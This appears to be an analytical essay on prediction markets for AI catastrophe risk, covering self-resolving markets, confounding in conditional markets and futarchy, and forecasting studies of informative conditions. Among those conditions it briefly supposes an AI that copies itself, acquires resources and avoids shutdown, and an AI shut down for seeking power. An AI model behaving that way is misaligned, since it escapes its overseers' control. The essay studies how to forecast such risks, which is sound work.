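A market can also settle on its own final forecast. In the simplest version, every YES share pays the closing price, so a trader who expects a close at 30% should buy at 20%. But this rewards manipulation, as does resolving an ambiguous market to its own price. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to make self-resolution safer by ending the market at a random moment.

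Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, gives her own probability and doesn't return. After each forecast, the market ends with a small probability. The organisers then treat the last forecast, r, as if it were the truth. If a trader moved the forecast from q₀ to q₁, her score is

r × ln(q₁ / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)).

Suppose a trader raises the market's estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%. She scores about 0.13 if the last trader's estimate is 30%, and loses about 0.04 if it is 10%. The final few traders get a flat fee instead of a score.

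The flat fee matters because a trader may be able to influence the person whose forecast determines her score. If she exaggerates and the next trader believes her, she profits from her own exaggeration. But if many people with independent evidence forecast after her and before the last trader, their evidence will outweigh her influence. The organisers therefore score only traders at least k places from the end. To score about 100 people with k = 50, they would end the market with probability 1/150 after each forecast.

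The required k depends on how informative each trader's evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues measure this with δ, which is zero for worthless evidence and higher for better evidence. They prove that the gap between a trader's true belief and what she expects the last trader to say is at most a constant times (1 − δ)^k. If δ is 0.1 and every piece of evidence has at least a 10% chance of appearing under either answer, the gap is at most 27 percentage points for k = 20 and about 1 point for k = 50. If δ is 0.01, lowering this bound to 1 point takes a k of more than 500. Evidence about extinction is probably weak, so a market on it might need a very large number of traders.

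With k large enough, no trader can gain by lying if she expects everyone else to be honest. The proof assumes that traders are perfectly rational and don't mind risk, that everyone knows this, and that they all start with the same beliefs. Each trader must reach different conclusions from different pieces of evidence, and given the true answer, one trader's evidence must reveal nothing about another's. There are also less helpful equilibria, such as one where everyone repeats the same number and scores zero.

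A market on AI extinction would fit these assumptions poorly. Traders have read the same books and blog posts, so their evidence isn't independent, and many of them disagree because they started with different priors. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that such a market could split into two groups, each dismissing the other as fools and pushing the price back toward its own view. It also raises concerns about the power of the last trader and about the assumption that traders don't care what the answer is, which is false for people who campaign for or against AI regulation.

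Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't tested their design and called for experiments. The existing evidence comes from simpler versions. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij ran self-resolving markets alongside otherwise identical ordinary ones and found their average accuracy "practically equivalent". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results, and no participants objected. But they had traded believing that the real results would decide their winnings, so this isn't evidence that self-resolution works.

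The same survey reports an experiment on "peer betting", a related method that pays people according to other people's answers. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to get a clue. People with a real bet on the answer did the most extra work, people betting on their peers did less, and people with no incentive did the least. So paying people to predict each other seems to provide part of the benefit of a real bet, at least when there is something to find out.

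*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a variant for play money in which a random draw settles the market, so a market that closes at 14% would resolve YES with a probability of 14%. It argues that traders will share what they know in a chat beforehand, though the argument isn't fully formal. The draw adds luck to everyone's winnings without changing the average.

McCluskey, who designed the corrigibility markets, thinks random stopping is a real improvement. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024), he reasons that if 5 of 100 traders are manipulators, there is only a 5% chance that one of them will make the final forecast. He would trust the method more if there were some chance that the actual outcome would eventually settle the market, because a trader who knows that only the final forecast matters has less reason to be honest.

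McCluskey also thinks it could help with the question of whether AI will destroy humanity, provided that later traders know more than earlier ones. If evidence of the danger accumulates gradually, someone who recognises it early will profit when the others catch up, and will still be alive to collect. The price would be too low if AI might kill everyone before traders learned anything new, because no later forecast would reward those who saw the danger coming. McCluskey would accept that bias because he prefers good incentives in some scenarios to none at all.

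## The coin-flip market: conditional prices and causal effects

If a conditional market has clear criteria, plenty of traders, and winners who would survive to collect their payouts, its price should be a good estimate of P(Y | C), the probability of outcome Y in worlds where condition C holds. But someone deciding whether to bring C about needs to know the probability of Y if somebody makes C happen. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(C)), and it can be much higher or lower than P(Y | C).

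*Introducing Decision Forecasts* is by FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts. The company asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. The model's estimate was about 62% if the US passed a law pausing frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't. It put the law's chance of passing at only 1.5%, and its explanation for the gap was that a government so opposed to a pause would enact one only after a terrible shock, not that pauses are dangerous. Traders in a well-run conditional market would have the same reason to price disaster higher under a pause.

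### A pause that looks dangerous

Here is an invented case in which a pause halves the risk of catastrophe in every situation:

| Situation | Chance | Chance of a pause | Catastrophe with a pause | Catastrophe without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frightening AI incident | 20% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| No incident | 80% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

A pause follows an incident in 10% of all cases and happens without one in another 4%. Two conditional markets on catastrophe should therefore settle at

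P(catastrophe | pause) = (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.025) / 0.14 = 15%,

P(catastrophe | no pause) = (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.05) / 0.86 = 9%.

Pausing halves the risk in this example. The risk would be 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 6% if the government paused whatever happened, and 12% if it never paused. A reader comparing the prices would conclude that pausing makes things worse, because most pauses happen in the dangerous worlds. The prices are still correct as conditional probabilities. The incident is a confounder, something that affects both the condition and the outcome.

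A confounder can also create a gap between conditional probabilities when the choice has no effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 LessWrong post, describes seven equally likely scenarios before an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. In two of them, North Korea attacks the US with a nuclear weapon, and would do so whoever won. Clinton wins in three scenarios, including one with an attack, and Bush wins in the other four, including the other attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, although changing the winner would never prevent an attack.

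In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight discusses a real play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The market price gave an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the other prices implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thought the obvious explanation was probably right: NATO and Russian planes might clash, and the conflict might escalate. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks. The prices alone don't show how much of the difference comes from each explanation.

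### Putting the market in charge

The gap matters most in futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposed form of government. People would vote on what they want, including how to measure national welfare. Conditional markets would then be used to estimate that measure with and without each proposed policy, and the government would adopt a policy if the estimate was higher with it. *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, dates the underlying idea of "decision markets" to April 1996. In a standard example, a company's board uses such markets to compare the expected share price if it fires the chief executive with the expected price if it doesn't.

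Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list the causal problem as "decision selection bias". A natural solution is to let the prices make the decision. If a government promises to follow the market whatever happens, an incident can cause a pause only by moving the prices, which traders can see. The 2015 LessWrong post recommended such an absolute commitment and said it would definitely work.

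Dynomight disagrees, using an example from Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who had suggested markets on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read that person's appeal. Suppose he reads only appeals priced above 25%, and a trader thinks an appeal priced at 30% should be at 20%. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree, the price will drop below 25%, and she will get a refund. If she is wrong, the price will probably stay up, Alexander will read the appeal, and her bet will count. She therefore does better not to bet, and without traders like her the price is too high. Reeves's headset market has the same flaw.

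Dynomight later reduced the argument to two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that this result is heads. Each coin has its own market, and the coin with the higher price when trading closes is flipped. Shares in that coin pay 1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other market get refunds.

Anyone choosing a coin on this information should choose A, but traders have a reason to pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands tails, they will sell B, the market will choose A, and B's buyers will get their money back. If people discover that B always lands heads, the market will choose B and B's buyers will win.

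### Bailey's experiment

Bolton Bailey, whose linked shares came up in the discussion of Harris's running mate, built this market on Manifold. Under the rules Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed.

Under that rule, a trader who buys B at price x before the announcement can't lose. There is a 59% chance that B always lands heads, in which case its price rises to nearly 1, the market chooses it, and she gains 1 − x. There is a 41% chance that it always lands tails, in which case the market chooses A and she gets x back. In theory, she should therefore be willing to pay almost 1 for B. Coin A should stay at 0.60, because the choice doesn't reveal how A will land.

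Traders behaved much as Dynomight had predicted. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, reports that they fairly quickly pushed coin B to 90%, although everyone knew that its chance of heads was 59%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

The formula for outcome-dependent N/A gives 90% if traders thought there was about a 14% chance that the market would choose the wrong coin after the announcement. They may instead have been unwilling to tie up mana for a return of a few percent.

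The market's decision rule worked well here despite the misleading price. By the close, everyone knew whether coin B always landed heads, so the rule could select B if it did and A otherwise. This gives heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 ≈ 84% of the time. The risk was that someone would see the prices before the announcement and conclude that B was the better coin to flip immediately.

One play-money market shows that this can happen, and that ordinary traders will follow the incentive even when they all know the true odds, but not how often real decisions have the same structure or how large the bias usually is. The newsletter compares the design to gerrymandering, a real problem for elected governments that people don't treat as proof that elections can't work. It lists three artificial features: traders knew the exact odds, someone revealed a secret before the market closed, and the market's own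 price determined which coin was used.

Of these, only the revealed secret seems essential. Traders unsure whether B's chance was 50% or 65% would still have reason to overpay for B. And if Bailey had looked at the coin himself and flipped it only if it always landed heads, B's buyers would have been just as safe.

The newsletter also reports a friendlier test, in which Manifold traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, he locked in his move and then opened three conditional markets, one each for rock, paper and scissors, on whether Manifold would win the best-of-seven match. Manifold played whichever move had the highest price, and the other two markets resolved N/A. Manifold won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is at most weak evidence for futarchy.

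### Who pushes the price over the line?

The best reply in the LessWrong discussion of Dynomight's argument concerns a trader whose own bet changes the decision. Suppose a market will flip a coin if its price is above 50%, and a trader who believes the chance of heads is 40% accidentally bids the price up to 51% just before the close. Because she moved the price herself, she can't take it as evidence that someone else learned something good about the coin, so she should sell. The commenter concludes that nobody should push an option into first place without believing it is the best, so the top price can be trusted even if the prices of unlikely options can't.

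Others added that the argument for coin B can't work if all the traders have the same information and reason the same way, because then they learn nothing new from the market's choice. For the argument to work, a trader also has to expect the market to gather enough information to make up for B's slightly worse odds. Dynomight accepted that someone who knows she is the last bidder should bid honestly, but replied that real traders have different information and would learn something from the closing price.

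Another of Dynomight's designs, which Hanson quotes, shows where the reply fails. It uses the same coins, but a random number from 1 to 30 is drawn each day. If the number is 1, the market closes at once and the higher-priced coin is flipped. If it is 2, traders learn what coin B is. On any other number, nothing happens. The flip and the announcement are equally likely to come first.

Suppose B is at 0.59, A is at 0.60, and a trader is considering buying enough shares of B, at about 0.60 each, to push it into first place. If the flip comes first, she loses an average of 0.01 per share. If the announcement comes first, she has a 59% chance of gaining 0.40 per share and otherwise gets a refund, for an average gain of about 0.24. Her expected profit is 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.11 per share, so she should push B into first place even though she knows it is the worse coin.

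At the fair price, expected gains equal expected losses:

0.59 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × 0.41 × x,

so x is about 0.74. Coin B would stay well above A until the announcement, and half the time the flip would come first and the market would choose the wrong coin. That costs only one percentage point here. But the same calculation puts B above 0.60 as long as its true chance of heads is more than about 43%, so the market could give up 17 points.

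Hanson accepts that prices in both designs are badly biased. He blames information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. If nothing new can arrive in that interval, the decision adds no information that isn't already in the price. This also settles much of the LessWrong argument, since the trader who pushes an option into first place has to bid honestly only if nobody will learn more before the decision. The 2015 post's author had made a similar point in the comments, explaining that his problem arises when traders expect an event to change both the decision and the outcome.

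Hanson proposes adding a "wait" option when the decision date is uncertain. Just before each possible flip, traders would price three choices: flip A now, flip B now, or decide later. If waiting were certain to reveal coin B's bias before the flip, "wait" would be worth 84%, B would fall to 59%, and A would stay at 60%. The value of learning more would then have its own market instead of inflating B's price.

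Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* adds that decision-makers should trade in the markets or reveal what they know, and should announce exactly when they will decide. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare. This is more plausible for a company's board than for a government considering an AI pause, because legislators might debate for months while new incidents occur, and officials might know about some of them from classified reports. Letting those officials bet on a catastrophe would also create a conflict of interest.

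### The bronze bull

A critic of futarchy on LessWrong argued in 2026 that the bias would arise even if nobody outside the market had private information. The critic's example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, which would do slightly more harm than good. Traders may believe that a market would approve such a waste only if the economy was strong, so they bet on high national welfare if the bull is approved and low welfare if it isn't.

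Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the market approves the bull in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times. Average welfare is then 80 with approval, before subtracting the cost of the bull, and 70 without it. If the bull costs 5, the price conditional on approval is still higher, at 75 compared with 70. A bank bailout could have the opposite problem and be rejected because approval suggests that a crisis is coming, and a pause on AI is more like the bailout than the bull.

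The mathematical version of the critic's argument assumes that approval is linked to good times. It doesn't derive this link from how people trade, although the critic calls it a superstition that traders make true by believing it. If the decision depends only on closing prices, and traders can see those prices as they make their last bets, their estimate of the economy should be the same whether they are pricing approval or rejection. The only remaining difference is the bull's cost, so the market should reject the bull. Hanson's point about timing therefore also answers the bull example, at least for a market that closes at a known moment and has enough well-informed traders at the end.

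Real markets meet these conditions only roughly. If a system averages prices over a week, people have time to learn about the economy, and traders may not be able to tell whether a price rose because of the bull or good economic news. So the bull example seems to me a good reason to distrust small gaps between prices, but a weak argument that futarchy would usually choose badly.

The same critic offers circumstantial evidence from Ford, which in the mid-2000s ran internal markets on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. Features with low and middling market prices did much worse than those prices implied. Perhaps traders reasoned that if managers paid to test an odd idea, it must have some merit. But Ford apparently never showed customers some of those features, so the evidence is inconclusive.

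### Deciding by dice

Choosing at random measures a causal effect more reliably. Dynomight suggests that a decision-maker roll a 20-sided die after trading ends. On a 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, which can include following the prices. On a 20, the bets count and the decision-maker flips a coin to choose the action.

Traders are paid only when a coin flip determines the choice, so they can ignore everything that would normally influence it. In the invented AI example, the coin flip is just as likely to result in a pause after an incident as in quiet times. The price of catastrophe given a pause therefore falls from 15% to the causal figure of 6%, and the price without a pause rises from 9% to 12%.

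The rule that only random cases pay is essential. Overcoming Bias proposes a more limited scheme in which a futarchy randomly rejects 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted, which should give good estimates of what happens without them. A commenter asked whether the market would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. It would, because if the system normally accepts half of all proposals, random rejections make up only 0.025 / 0.525, or about 5%, of all rejections, so they would hardly change the price in a market that pays out on every rejection.

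With this remedy, however, nearly every bet ends in a refund. With a 20-sided die and a coin, each option's market pays out 2.5% of the time. By the rule for unlikely conditions, a one-point fee then makes it unprofitable to correct errors of up to 40 points. Rolling the die more often would give traders a stronger incentive but force the decision-maker to take more bad actions.

Dynomight describes another design that increases the size of some bets instead. If an appeal's price ends above 25%, Alexander always reads it and the bets count as usual. If the price ends lower, he reads it only a tenth of the time, but when he does, the bets are ten times as large. A trader's average stake is the same in both cases, so she has no reason to distort her forecast. But she must be able to cover a loss ten times larger, and Alexander still has to read some appeals that look hopeless.

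Random payouts also make manipulation more attractive. The critic who imagined the bronze bull gives the example of a company that wants a government contract. The government lets chance decide 1% of the time and otherwise chooses the company with the higher price 80% of the time. By inflating its own price, the company gets a 79% chance of the contract and risks its stake only 0.5% of the time. It could in principle bet almost 160 times the contract's value and still break even. This is an upper limit, because the company might have won some contracts anyway. However, people betting against it would also be paid only 0.5% of the time. Manipulation is also possible without random decisions. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for someone proposing a change to a cryptocurrency project to make approval look valuable, and concludes that such systems still need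 human reviewers.

Some randomisation could be worth the risk even for a decision as large as an AI pause. If a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 12% to 6%, a 2.5% chance of choosing wrongly at random adds 0.15 percentage points of risk, while misleading prices could add the full 6 points. But traders would have to believe that a legislature would obey the coin, and no single legislature can order other countries to join an international pause. A pause decided by a coin toss might also have less public support than one that followed a long debate, so even an accurate price might not apply to the kind of pause people want to know about. Dynomight, who likes randomisation, still hoped that NATO wouldn't use it to decide on a no-fly zone.

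The method works much better for smaller and more numerous decisions. Dynomight imagines collecting proposals for a hundred expensive medical or social trials, opening a market on each, and funding five at random. Those five markets pay out, the other 95 give refunds, and the funder uses the market prices to choose more trials. A foundation with a hundred AI safety proposals could do the same if it could measure what each was meant to achieve.

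### What the criteria can do

Without randomization, a question writer can still remove some of the bias by specifying when and how the condition must occur. The simplest fix is to require the condition to come before the outcome. A market on whether an AI catastrophe happens by 2030, conditional on a pause by 2030, would count a catastrophe in 2027 that led to a pause in 2028. If the pause has to begin by June 2027 and only later catastrophes count, the catastrophe can't have caused the pause.

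Specifying dates doesn't remove confounders. Dynomight gives the example of a billionaire who buys a company, fires a terrible chief executive and then destroys the company out of spite. The share price falls after the firing, even though the firing was a good idea. Similarly, an incident in May 2027 could cause both a pause in June and a catastrophe in August.

The writer can account for known confounders by putting them in the condition. In the invented example, a market on catastrophe "if there is a pause and no AI incident has killed more than 100 people beforehand" would trade at 2.5%, and its counterpart without a pause at 5%. If another pair covered cases with an incident, a reader could weight the prices by the chance of an incident and recover the causal figures of 6% and 12%. But every additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets. Ten confounders would require 2,048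 markets, almost all of which would resolve N/A, and people may not agree on which confounders to include. The criteria also can't exclude an incident that only the government knows about.

A close vote can partly substitute for a coin flip. Hanson has suggested markets on the effects of an election that count only if the result is nearly tied, because the winner is then partly a matter of luck. For AI, one market could apply if the Senate passes a particular pause bill by no more than two votes, and another if it rejects the bill by no more than two. Circumstances should then be similar in both cases. But a narrow win could have its own consequences, such as a weak pause that the next Congress repeals.

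FutureSearch lists four conditions under which it thinks a forecast is likely to reflect causes: one person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A grant meets all four, since one funder has the application in hand and can't easily get the money back. A law pausing AI usually fails at least two, because hundreds of legislators decide and can change their minds. FutureSearch tells its forecasting model to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to treat each choice as a separate hypothetical. These instructions are sensible, but the evidence that they work is the company's own reading of the model's reasoning, and they didn't fix the forecast about the pause.

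Every restriction also makes the condition less likely to occur. In the invented example, requiring that no incident precede the pause lowers the condition's probability from 14% to 4%. With a one-point fee, this raises the smallest pricing error worth correcting from about 7 points to 25, far more than the 2.5-point effect the two markets were supposed to measure.

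## Conditional trees and conditional pairs: measuring whether a condition is informative

A condition is informative if learning whether it holds is expected, on average, to change the forecast of the outcome a lot. Adding restrictions to a condition can make the conditional price easier to interpret, but it can also mean that people would learn very little from the market whichever way it resolved. Anyone choosing between conditions therefore needs to estimate how much the forecast would change on finding out that each one holds, or that it doesn't.

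### How far the forecast moves

Let c be the probability that the condition holds, p1 the probability of the outcome if it does, and p0 the probability if it doesn't. Before anyone knows the answer, the forecast is

P = c × p1 + (1 − c) × p0.

If the condition holds, the forecast changes by p1 − P, which equals (1 − c)(p1 − p0). If it fails, the forecast changes by −c(p1 − p0). These changes average zero, since anyone who expected her forecast to rise should already have raised it. Squaring them first stops them from cancelling out, and the expected squared change is

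c(1 − c)²(p1 − p0)² + (1 − c)c²(p1 − p0)² = c(1 − c)(p1 − p0)².

Here are two invented conditions, both of which leave the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%:

| Condition | c | p1 | p0 | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare disaster | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| A common warning sign | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.002 |

Using unrounded values, the disaster is about three times as informative as the warning sign, even though a market conditional on it would resolve N/A 98% of the time. Learning whether the catastrophe itself happens would remove all the uncertainty, which is P(1 − P), or 0.09. Learning about the disaster removes about 6% of that, and learning about the warning sign removes about 2%.

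Traders would price the warning-sign market much more reliably. With a one-point fee, a trader breaks even when the price is off by 2.5 points in the warning-sign market and by 50 points in the disaster market. The disaster market could therefore stay at 10%, the overall risk, even if the right price were 60%. Readers would then conclude that the more informative condition made no difference.

Question writers can often make a condition more likely by loosening it, for example by requiring a thousand deaths instead of a million. The measure also equals c(p1 − P)² / (1 − c), so doubling c makes a rare condition more informative as long as the rise in the forecast, p1 − P, shrinks by less than about 30%. Suppose a million deaths would raise the forecast by 50 points, and a thousand deaths are twice as likely. The looser condition is more informative if it would still raise the forecast by more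 than about 35 points. It also halves the break-even error.

A condition can be informative without causing the outcome. A symptom can be as informative as a cause, so people shouldn't necessarily try to bring about or prevent a condition just because it is informative.

### Asking experts for warning signs

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) listed how "probative" a question is as something forecasting tournaments should measure. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which tests forecasting methods, then looked for probative questions about AI in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

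The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which was the study's "ultimate question". The interviewee then suggested events that would greatly raise that estimate if they happened by an early date, usually 2030. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely. After choosing the best one and giving a new estimate, the interviewee did the same for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows whether an event happens and how the forecast changes. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

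FRI's staff turned the interviews into 75 questions and wrote the resolution criteria, so the experts didn't have to. For each question, the staff looked for cases in which the criteria would give a misleading yes or no, and adjusted thresholds that made either answer too certain.

One expert imagined AI systems locking many people out of an important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The resulting question, "administrative disempowerment", resolves YES if AI systems in any country do at least one of several things by 2030, such as stopping 1% of the population from using much of their money for a year or 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

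The question included the reference point that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, that was more than 1% of the population, although most of the freezes probably didn't last a year. An oversensitive fraud detector could therefore come fairly close to meeting the criteria without doing anything resembling a takeover. The criteria also dropped the requirement of an inadequate response, which made the question easier to resolve and more likely to resolve YES, but made a YES less informative about the danger the expert had in mind.

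### What the forecasters found informative

Eight superforecasters gave one-minute forecasts on all 75 questions, and FRI used these forecasts to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven AI experts each answered three or six of the same questions. Everyone gave an overall probability of extinction, the probability of the condition, and the probability of extinction if the condition held. Those three determine p0, the probability of extinction if the condition did not hold.

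McCaslin and colleagues measure informativeness with logarithms instead of squares. Their "value of information" is

c × D(p1, P) + (1 − c) × D(p0, P),

where D(p, P) = p × ln(p / P) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − P)).

This is the improvement a forecaster can expect in her logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, from learning whether the condition holds. Dividing it by the improvement she can expect from learning the outcome itself gives the share of her uncertainty that the condition removes. The two invented conditions above score 4.8% and 2.8% on this scale, so the rare disaster still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

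The logarithmic version gives more weight to proportional changes in small probabilities. That suits the superforecasters, whose average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.25%. The experts' average was 17%. The next table shows the average share of uncertainty that some of the conditions would remove for each group:

| Condition | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response doesn't help | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
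| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high and signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

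Superforecasters tended to prefer conditions in which AI does visible harm, while the experts cared more about whether anyone had learned to align it. Questions with deadlines in 2030 reduced the experts' uncertainty by an average of 0.6%, compared with 5.9% for questions with later deadlines. These experts may therefore learn very little from a market that resolves soon enough to attract traders.

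The rankings are fragile because only four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounted for most of the score for administrative disempowerment. This person gave it a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which removes 25% of their uncertainty on FRI's scale. The average for the other seven superforecasters is about 0.5%. On the squared measure, the same person's answers remove only about 5% of their uncertainty, so the result also depends on the choice of formula.

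The question about aligned AGI shows how resolution criteria can group very different outcomes together. It resolves YES if no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned by 2070, whether because every AGI was dangerous or because nobody had built one. On average, a YES would raise the experts' estimates of extinction risk by half and lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a YES as a sign that AGI hadn't arrived.

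Suppose there is a 30% chance of no AGI by 2070, a 20% chance of misaligned AGI and a 50% chance of aligned AGI, with extinction risks of 0%, 50% and 4% respectively. The question as FRI wrote it has c = 0.50, p1 = 0.20 and p0 = 0.04, so the expected squared change is 0.0064. A question on whether *misaligned* AGI exists has c = 0.20, p1 = 0.50 and p0 = 0.025, so the expected squared change is 0.036. The second question would be more than five times as informative, even though it is less likely to resolve YES.

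### Nine times better than popular questions?

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters about ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A Manifold market about AI movies had 1,023 traders, the most in the comparison, and removed 0.00% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction.

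This comparison favours the interviews because FRI chose most of its 13 contenders from a pool of 75, partly using quick ratings from the same superforecasters, but chose the rival questions mainly for their popularity. People trade in a market on AI movies because the topic interests them, whether or not the question is informative. Leaving out the one extreme answer on administrative disempowerment would also cut the ninefold ratio by about a third.

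The platforms' popular questions did better with the experts. The experts rated only two of them, and one, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, ranked third among the 13 questions they saw. It removed 4.2% of the experts' uncertainty but only 0.1% of the superforecasters', so how informative a question is can depend on who is forecasting.

Seven of the superforecasters later considered all sixteen combinations of four leading conditions. Their average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four bad events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Asking about combinations is necessary because the conditions overlap. An AI that kills a million people has probably sought power too, so learning about both events removes less uncertainty than the sum of their scores suggests. Sixteen conditional markets could cover the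 same scenarios, but fifteen of them would resolve N/A.

A survey avoids that problem but has others. FRI paid participants a fixed sum, so nobody earned more for being right. Forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first, with c × p1 larger than P, which would make extinction together with the condition more likely than extinction overall. There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately several decades ahead.

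The study also measures how people *expect* to change their minds. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey on combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster's overall estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another's rose from 1% to 4.2%. Superforecasters had expected, on average, a smaller change than these fourfold increases from all but two of the conditions. FRI suggests asking people again after the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they update as they predicted.

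### Conditions that bring people together

A condition can be informative to two people without bringing their forecasts closer together. FRI's "value of discrimination" therefore measures how much a condition should reduce their disagreement. It compares their current disagreement with the disagreement expected once they know whether the condition came true, weighting the YES and NO cases by a compromise between their estimates of how likely each is.

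Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used both measures in an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about it, and were researchers who worked on AI safety or otherwise knew the subject well.

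The outcome this time was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups read each other's arguments, met on video calls and could summarise the other side's case well. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said the reason was the response of policymakers and the public to AI.

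Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", conditions that might explain the gap, and everyone forecast the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would cut the expected gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

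Such a dramatic finding would help so little because two people who agree on c can't expect a condition to bring them closer on average. Suppose a worried person is at 25%, a sceptic is at 1%, and both give the condition a 20% chance. If it holds, they would move to 6.2% and 3.4%, a gap of about 3 points. If it fails, they would move to 29.7% and 0.4%, a gap of about 29 points. The average gap, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 24 points, the same as before.

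The expected gap can shrink if the two people disagree about c, the probability that the condition holds, because the answer will then surprise one of them more. Suppose the worried person puts c at 50% and would move to 35% if the condition holds and 15% if it fails. The sceptic puts c at 10% and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. FRI's compromise is the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a c of 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 29.5 + 0.75 × 14.5, or about 18 points, compared with 24 now. A good condition for a question meant to settle an argument is therefore an event that one side expects and the other doesn't.

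In that example, most of the agreement comes from the event not happening. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the METR question similarly, saying that sceptics would take a real demonstration seriously and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. The question could resolve YES at any time before the deadline, but it can resolve NO only in 2030.

Sceptics with low forecasts must also think that any condition that would greatly raise those forecasts is unlikely. Since c × p1 can't exceed P, someone at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to an event that would raise her estimate to 20%. By her estimate, a conditional market on such an event would have at least a 99.4% chance of resolving N/A.

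The worried group's other leading cruxes mostly concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AIs caught seeking power. Near-term economic growth and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, although people often discuss them. Both groups would learn a lot from finding out whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. A survey could easily resolve that condition, but it is informative only if those peers have learned something from another source.

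Much of the gap also came from the 2100 deadline. When participants considered a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human wellbeing, the worried group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. In a market that ends in 2100, this would look largely like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

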